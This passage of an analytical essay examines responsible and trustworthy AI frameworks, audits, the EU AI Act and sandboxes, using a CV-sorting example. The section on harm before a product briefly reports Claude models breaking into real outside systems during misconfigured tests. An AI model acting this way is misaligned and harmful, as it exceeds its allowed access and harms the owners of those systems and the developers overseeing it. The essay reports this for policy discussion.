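It isn't clear whether the new version passes, because its error rate is below 10% overall but above 10% for people who trained abroad, and the specification doesn't define which figure counts. The roadmap has no rule for this either, because it leaves the choice of metrics to each application. The first audit could not have found the fault, since its test set contained nobody who trained abroad, but the roadmap's return from monitoring to redesign allowed the developer to correct it. This correction depended on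 the employer rereading rejected applications. An employer that checked only the people it interviewed would have missed most of the problem.

Governance runs alongside all these steps. The authors distinguish it from regulation, which consists of formal rules made by governments, and use it for the wider set of policies and practices through which organisations manage AI, such as ethics committees. They close with ten lessons:

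1. Trustworthy AI is critical for complying with regulation and managing risk.
2. Auditors need metrics, and developers should follow ISO and IEEE standards as they appear.
3. Explanations and communication with users and regulators build trust.
4. People are more likely to accept certified systems.
5. International discussions of governance, such as the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, should promote safety, innovation and inclusivity.
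6. Developers should take diverse perspectives into account.
7. Regulation and innovation should converge.
8. Human decisions remain crucial in high-risk settings, but productivity will depend on people working well with AI.
9. Safety and security require continuous monitoring, especially in systems that interact with an open world.
10. Rules, standards and audit methods must adapt quickly enough to keep up with AI.

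These are recommendations more than lessons from experience, since the paper reports no system built by following the roadmap. The CV-sorting case supports the second recommendation most clearly.

### Robustness and the line between the two terms

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues write that robustness and sustainability "are not relevant to responsibility" when they separate responsible from trustworthy AI. But the CV-sorting tool failed because it wasn't robust: its accuracy fell when its inputs changed. They also want responsible systems to comply with the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust, so an auditor who followed their definition would have to check robustness.

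Other passages of the same paper also contradict the sentence. The paper describes six levels of robustness. Level 0 has no added protection, level 1 copes with changes in the data, levels 2, 3 and 4 withstand one risk, several risks and all known risks respectively, and level 5 also takes account of human values and user feedback. The tool in the example did not reach level 1. The paper recommends level 5 for high-risk applications and makes robustness a core part of the owner's accountability procedures.

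On a charitable reading, robustness is a condition of responsibility only where a law or specification demands it, not part of what responsibility means. This fits the definition and Herrera and his coauthors' remark that different domains may call for different degrees of compliance with the seven requirements. But it implies that a fragile tool could count as responsible in a country whose law and industry standards don't mention robustness. Herrera and his coauthors say that an audit should also cover ethical demands, which might rule out such a tool, but they don't specify which ones an auditor should apply.

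The use of trustworthy AI as an umbrella term for responsible AI is also inconsistent. If trustworthy AI includes all the demands of responsible AI and adds more, every trustworthy system is responsible but some responsible systems are not trustworthy. Shortly afterwards, however, the authors describe responsible AI systems as ones that meet the requirements for trustworthy AI and also comply with AI regulation, which would make every responsible system trustworthy. Compliance shouldn't be an extra condition, because lawfulness is already one of the three pillars of trustworthy AI.

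Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues fix most of this in their 2025 paper. They drop the sentence about relevance. They include robustness among the AI Act requirements that an audit must cover, and again under AI safety, which they make a main goal of accountability. They also redefine trustworthy AI as a "paradigm" that covers the technical approaches and tools for safe, legal and ethical systems. Herrera had already called it a technical approach in his 2023 keynote. On this view, developers use those tools to build responsible AI systems, and there is no longer a question of which term contains the other. The introduction keeps some of the old contrast, since it still lists robustness among the things that trustworthy AI adds.

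### Liability and explanation

In explaining their definition of a responsible system, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) say that accountability establishes liability. Their discussion of the expert group's seventh requirement broadens the term to include giving explanations and recommendations to people disadvantaged by a wrong decision.

The difference matters to the applicants in the example. Suppose 36 of the 40 errors among people who trained abroad were rejections of qualified candidates. Since recruiters reread a tenth of the applications, the tool probably rejected about 360 such people that month. Liability determines whether the developer or the employer has to compensate them. The authors note that someone who uses a ready-made product for a different purpose can become responsible for the consequences. Lawyers could dispute whether a new group of applicants counts as a new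 purpose, but the written operational design domain would at least show that the employer had used the tool outside it.

Being answerable to the 360 people means telling them what went wrong, and preferably reconsidering them. An employer could do this without paying their claims, or pay without explaining anything, so an auditor deciding whether the employer is accountable needs to know whether the definition requires answerability or payment.

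The 2025 paper doesn't settle this and adds a third meaning. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues keep liability in their explanation of the definition, but their chapter on accountability is mostly about continuous monitoring. They discuss explanations mainly under auditability, as a way for users and auditors to understand a system. When monitoring finds a problem, their process has essentially two steps: analyse the incident and mitigate the risk, then audit the redesigned system. That protects future applicants but does little for the 360 whom the tool has already rejected. The 2023 paper discussed redress, a procedure for correcting or reversing a wrong outcome. The roadmap would be better if it included redress as a separate step after incident analysis.

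In the abstract of the January 2026 version, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe accountability as both proactive and reactive across the whole life of a system. This matches the original definition better than a division at the moment of deployment, but it leaves open whether accountability consists of compensation, reasons or both. The 2025 version had four dimensions, including regulatory context. The new version replaces regulatory context with domain definition and separates auditability from accountability, which gives five dimensions: domain definition, trustworthy AI design, auditability, accountability and governance. Adding domain definition gives the operational design domain the prominence that the CV-sorting example suggests it needs.

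### Missing metrics and attempts to supply them

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues acknowledge that much of the roadmap is unfinished. They call certification "understudied", because it has to wait for audit methods and for standards that were still in draft. Auditors also need metrics for each high-risk scenario, and developers need assessment lists for each, including lists of what a system should be able to explain. A year later, the January 2026 abstract still listed adapting to particular sectors and practical implementation as challenges.

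For auditing, they point to Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), who in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* borrow two concepts from automated driving: the operational design domain and behaviour competency, which is roughly what a system must be able to do within that domain. They use both to quantify the risks that remain after safeguards are in place. For the CV-sorting tool, handling foreign qualifications could become a separate competency with its own error limit. The second audit would then have had a clear result.

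Papademas and colleagues try to measure trustworthiness as a whole. They start from the ALTAI checklist and want to make assessment less subjective than it is when developers fill in the list themselves. They represent the requirements, their main aspects and the components of those aspects as nodes in a network, then apply two algorithms that computer scientists first developed for ranking web pages. In the first, PageRank, a node scores highly if high-scoring nodes link to it. Its standard form is

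sᵢ = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ sⱼ/Lⱼ

where sᵢ is the score of node i, N is the number of nodes, d is a constant between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over every node j that links to i, with Lⱼ the number of links leaving j. TrustRank works in much the same way but gives the starting share only to a few nodes that someone has selected as trusted, so that trust spreads outwards from them.

This makes the calculation repeatable and can show which components the others depend on. It still requires subjective judgement, because someone has to decide which nodes link to which and where trust begins. The scores also depend on how the network represents the system, so the rise in the CV-sorting tool's error rate from 8% to 14% would affect them only if an assessor entered it. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to meet each of its requirements, so a good overall score could not compensate for failing one.

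## Regulating uses of AI rather than research

Auditors check a system against rules, so the notion of a responsible AI system is only as good as the rules lawmakers write. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues argue that those rules should cover the products companies sell and how people use them, but not scientific research.

### An argument in three premises

The 2023 paper doesn't set this argument out in one place, but its chapters on regulation and auditing supply three premises, and its last chapter supplies the conclusion:

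1. The harm an AI system does depends on what people use it for.
2. Legal duties should therefore be proportionate to the risk of the use.
3. Auditors can check whether a system fulfils those duties.
4. So the law should regulate products and their use, not scientific progress.

The first premise is attractive because the same text classifier can be harmless as a spam filter and high-risk as a CV filter. A law aimed at the technique would either burden the spam filter needlessly or leave job applicants unprotected. It would also become outdated quickly. This is a reason to prefer the Commission's definition of AI, which doesn't depend on any particular technology.

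The authors state their conclusion in two ways that aren't equivalent. In the chapter on regulation, they defend regulating "usages rather than models and technology themselves". In the last chapter, they write that the law should regulate "products and its usage". A language model that a company sells is both a model and a product, so the law would cover it under the second wording but not the first.

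Neither wording follows from the premises alone. The premises support regulating uses of AI, but they support exempting research only if research itself can do no serious harm, which the authors never argue.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many well-known researchers signed one or both.

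Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues discuss the two documents together with remarks by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and call regulation "a key for consensus" among them. They take the letter mainly as a sign that AI is developing faster than the law, and they quote its request for systems that are more interpretable, robust and trustworthy, which is close to their own programme. They don't say whether the laboratories should have paused. They describe the dispute over how close AI is to threatening humanity's existence but don't take a side.

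The claim about consensus is weaker than it sounds, because people can accept that some regulation is necessary and still disagree about which stage of AI development it should reach. Harari wanted safety checks before release, Altman wanted licences, and the letter called for a halt to training. Strict rules for CV filters will not satisfy someone who wants training to stop. The authors also argue that regulation helped people agree about the benefits and limits of earlier technologies, including social networks, but people still disagree sharply about what social networks should be allowed to do.

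Their neutrality about the threat also causes a problem for the argument. If a model could soon become dangerous because of what it can do, whatever its owner intends, then harm no longer depends only on use. The first premise is much more plausible if such models are a long way off, so its truth depends partly on the question the authors leave open.

After the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety published three policy proposals. The first would make developers legally liable for harm, with no exemption for makers of general-purpose systems. The second would have regulators look beyond the application layer, the finished service a customer sees, and hold companies responsible for the data and design choices behind it. The third would have people oversee high-risk systems. Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors write that all three promote AI safety.

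### Systems whose uses nobody has fixed

A law that regulates uses is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Suppose the employer in the earlier example asks a general chatbot to rank the applications instead of buying a CV-sorting tool. This is a high-risk use, and by repurposing the chatbot the employer may take on the legal duties of a provider, including checking the quality of training data it has never seen. The company that trained the model knows the data but may not know that the model is being used for recruitment. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the builders of a base model need not know how others will later adapt it, or for what purpose.

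*General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)* (Triguero, Molina and colleagues, 2023) helps to state the problem exactly by distinguishing closed-world from open-world systems. Isaac Triguero, now the director of DaSCI, is the first of its five authors, and Herrera is the last. At time t, a system has N tasks, T₁ to T_N. In a closed world, it will never have any others, and adding one would mean retraining the whole system. In an open world, K new tasks, T_(N+1) to T_(N+K), arise at a later time t + Δt. There may be little data on them, so the system has to draw on what it learned from the earlier tasks.

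A regulator can list all the uses of a closed-world system and assign each to a risk level. For an open-world system the list is incomplete by definition, because an auditor can't test the system on tasks that nobody has thought of yet. An operational design domain would help, since the provider could state that the system is unsuitable for recruitment, but it wouldn't stop an employer from using the system to recruit.

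Triguero and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, because they write about how to design such systems, not how to legislate for them. They object to a definition that covers only the most capable systems, because they think it would neglect other useful lines of research. But they call for rules on how to audit general-purpose models and hold someone accountable for them, which would make the models themselves subject to regulation.

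Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues address the difficulty by asking for "dynamic" regulation that keeps up with both new uses and new kinds of system. One of their examples of a new use is decoding text from brain activity with a language model. In the research they cite, this worked only if the person cooperated, but they warn that it may not always need cooperation. Lawmakers can respond to such a use by adding it to the high-risk list. In May 2023, members of the European Parliament proposed adding both systems that influence voters and the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms. The final Act includes the systems that influence voters but not the recommender systems.

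For general-purpose AI, the same members of parliament wanted providers to assess and reduce risks and to register their models in an EU database. The authors support such rules because they fear that leaving these models unregulated would have consequences that are hard to reverse.

Regulating only uses is compatible with adding a use to a list, but not with scrutinizing training data and design or requiring a developer to reduce a model's risks before anyone has chosen a use for it. The authors' recommendations therefore go further than the position they say they defend. The recommendations do fit the wording of the last chapter, since a model on the market is a product, and that wording states their view better.

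The final AI Act also regulates general-purpose models themselves, which it defines by their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, however the provider places them on the market. The provider must document the model, publish a summary of its training content, have a copyright policy and give information to companies that build on the model. In the recruitment example, this last duty would help a company that turned the model into a CV-sorting product get the information it needs.

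Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of society. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words it learns from). A model with 500 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold:

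6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This calculation does not include use. One can still defend a modified first premise, that harm depends on use but the law has to go by a model's capability, or a rough proxy for it, when nobody can foresee the uses. Other institutions were moving in this direction at the time. The G20's 2019 principles and UNESCO's 2021 principles dealt with AI systems in general and distinguished them, if at all, by application. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the G7's 2023 Hiroshima process was the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by capability.

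### Harm that comes before a product

Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors don't consider harm that a developer causes while testing its own models. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. No customer had put the models to a risky use, so a law that covered only customers' uses of AI would not have applied to these tests, although other laws, such as those on computer misuse, might have.

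The authors could reply that a test is also a use. Regulators could then set rules for containing experiments without deciding what scientists may investigate, much as biosafety rules govern how a laboratory handles a pathogen but not what it studies about it. This reply keeps most of the conclusion's appeal, but the authors would have to give up the idea that regulation should begin with products. They would also have to accept that the law would regulate some research, though not its aims.

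The AI Act already partly regulates uses rather than research. It generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also deal with risks from the model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

### Sandboxes and Spain's pilot

The third premise, that auditors can check compliance, was partly a forecast in 2023. Herrera predicted in his keynote paper that audit methods for all the necessary high-risk scenarios would exist "in the next few years". He and his co-authors expected regulatory sandboxes to help produce these methods.

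In a sandbox, a company and a public authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system over a limited period. The authority supervises the tests and advises the company on its legal duties. When the period ends, the authority issues a report that the company can use as evidence in its conformity assessment. The company remains liable for damage to other people, but under the final Act the authority may not fine it for breaking the Act if it followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

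In a sandbox, a supervisor who compared the CV-sorting tool's test data with the employer's plans might have noticed that nobody in the data had trained abroad, and the developer could have corrected this before the tool rejected anyone. The sandbox would have been less useful if the employer had decided to advertise abroad only later. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues allow for such changes by having sandboxes also serve as a channel for monitoring data after deployment, and they want independent bodies to repeat the assessment periodically.

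They also describe two ways sandboxes let governments experiment. A government can waive certain rules for participants, or a national framework can let local authorities try out their own rules. European regulators had already used sandboxes for financial technology and blockchain. In one passage, the authors write that the European approach requires the use of a sandbox before sale. The final Act obliges member states to provide sandboxes but does not require companies to use them.

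The authors considered sandboxes "still far from maturity". They wrote that nobody had worked out guidelines for auditing algorithms quickly and effectively in a sandbox, and that developers had yet to build systems for high-risk scenarios that had passed the necessary audits. They also reported concerns about the lack of sound methods for assessing AI's effects on society, and about conflicts between national procedures and EU coordination.

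When they wrote, Spain was leading a pilot. The government set its rules by royal decree in November 2023 and chose twelve high-risk systems for it in 2025. The pilot's main public product is a set of guides from AESIA on meeting the Act's requirements, including the data guideline already mentioned. The guides help with the first problem by giving companies and auditors a common reference. They provide little evidence on the second, because a guide can explain what to document and test without showing that any system has passed.

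### The timetable in December 2026

The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. Most duties on high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July. The Commission's proposal for that amendment gave December 2027 as the latest starting date for the stand-alone systems in the annex and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

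This order is awkward for the 2023 paper's argument. The rules that apply to a model whatever its use are in force, but most of the rules that depend on use, which are central to that argument, are not yet in force. In 2025 Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues expected progress on assessment lists for each high-risk scenario during the two years before the Act's main duties took effect. The postponement allows more time to write the lists, but it also delays the first evidence on whether mandatory assessments work.

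### Acceptable risk is not the same as trustworthiness

Successful audits would not answer an objection from Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, three researchers on the law and ethics of AI. They argue that the AI Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Experts judge whether a risk is acceptable by weighing it against a system's benefits. Even if they accept the risk, the public may not have reason to trust the system or the institution that uses it.

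The specification of the CV-sorting tool allows errors in up to 10% of applications. A certificate would show an applicant that the tool stays within this limit, but not that the limit is fair or that the employer will listen to someone the tool has wrongly rejected.

As Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report the objection, it includes four difficulties for the Commission's attempt to signal that AI in the public sector is trustworthy:

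- It is uncertain what leads people to trust public institutions that use AI.
- People may trust a system more or less than it deserves.
- Hidden behavioural factors influence which risks people accept.
- The process needs impartial intermediaries.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt also warn that attempts to engineer trust can backfire. Herrera and his co-authors reply briefly, calling these problems "curves in the road" and saying that regulation can still bring the different sides together. This doesn't answer the objection that the regulation itself treats two different ideas as one. Their proposal for independent assessors does address the need for impartial intermediaries, though they don't make the connection.

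Earlier in the paper, they cite the same article when they predict that the Act will become a global standard by uniting acceptable risk and trustworthiness in a single framework. They present this combination as a strength, although their source treats it as a confusion. The objection applies at least as strongly to the 2025 paper, which promises a roadmap to "society's trust" and predicts that certification will give people confidence. Certification may give them good reason for confidence, but only if they accept the standard behind it and can dispute the result.

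### Herrera on safety, bans and a pause

In his keynote paper, Herrera defines AI safety as a field that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI. The field includes alignment and machine ethics, which aim to make systems moral and beneficial, and work on robustness and monitoring, which deals with attacks, malicious use and hidden backdoors. Herrera also includes the norms and policies that promote safety. The 2025 paper also treats alignment as one part of safety, alongside robustness and monitoring.

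This definition is broad, but his work concentrates on reliability. In 2024 he gave a keynote in Yokohama on using fuzzy systems for safe and reliable AI, according to DaSCI's *The International Summer School organised by the University of Granada* (2024). The same page reports a prize for a paper by Del Ser and others on systems that must stay accurate and robust as their surroundings change, and describes robustness as "safe and reliable behaviour". Reliability alone does not make a system aligned, because a system can reliably pursue a harmful goal.

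Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss safety mainly under accountability, which in their scheme begins after certification. That is late to look for alignment problems. If a model has learned to pursue the wrong goals, its developer would want to know before releasing it, and perhaps before testing it with internet access.

On 1 March 2023, Herrera made his best-known remark on prohibition, that banning AI tools "would be nonsense" (García-Ruiz, 2023, *Francisco Herrera*). According to an extract in Universidad Javeriana's *Prohibir la Inteligencia Artificial*, he was responding to the University of Seville and others, which had forbidden students to use ChatGPT for their assignments. He said that nobody could enforce such bans and that universities would have to find new ways to teach and assess. He added that the speed of change was creating constant uncertainty.

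The interview can't be a response to the pause letter, which appeared three weeks later, and opposing a ban on ChatGPT in universities doesn't imply opposing a pause in training. The keynote paper Herrera wrote later that year mentions neither the letter nor superintelligence. In his recorded response to the letter, he and five co-authors recommend regulation and take no position on the pause.

Herrera has been slightly more definite about human-level AI. Triguero, Herrera and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "we might still be far from achieving" a machine that could perform any intellectual task as a person would. They gave this as a reason to study general-purpose systems, which already existed, and did not discuss what governments should do if this judgment turned out to be wrong.
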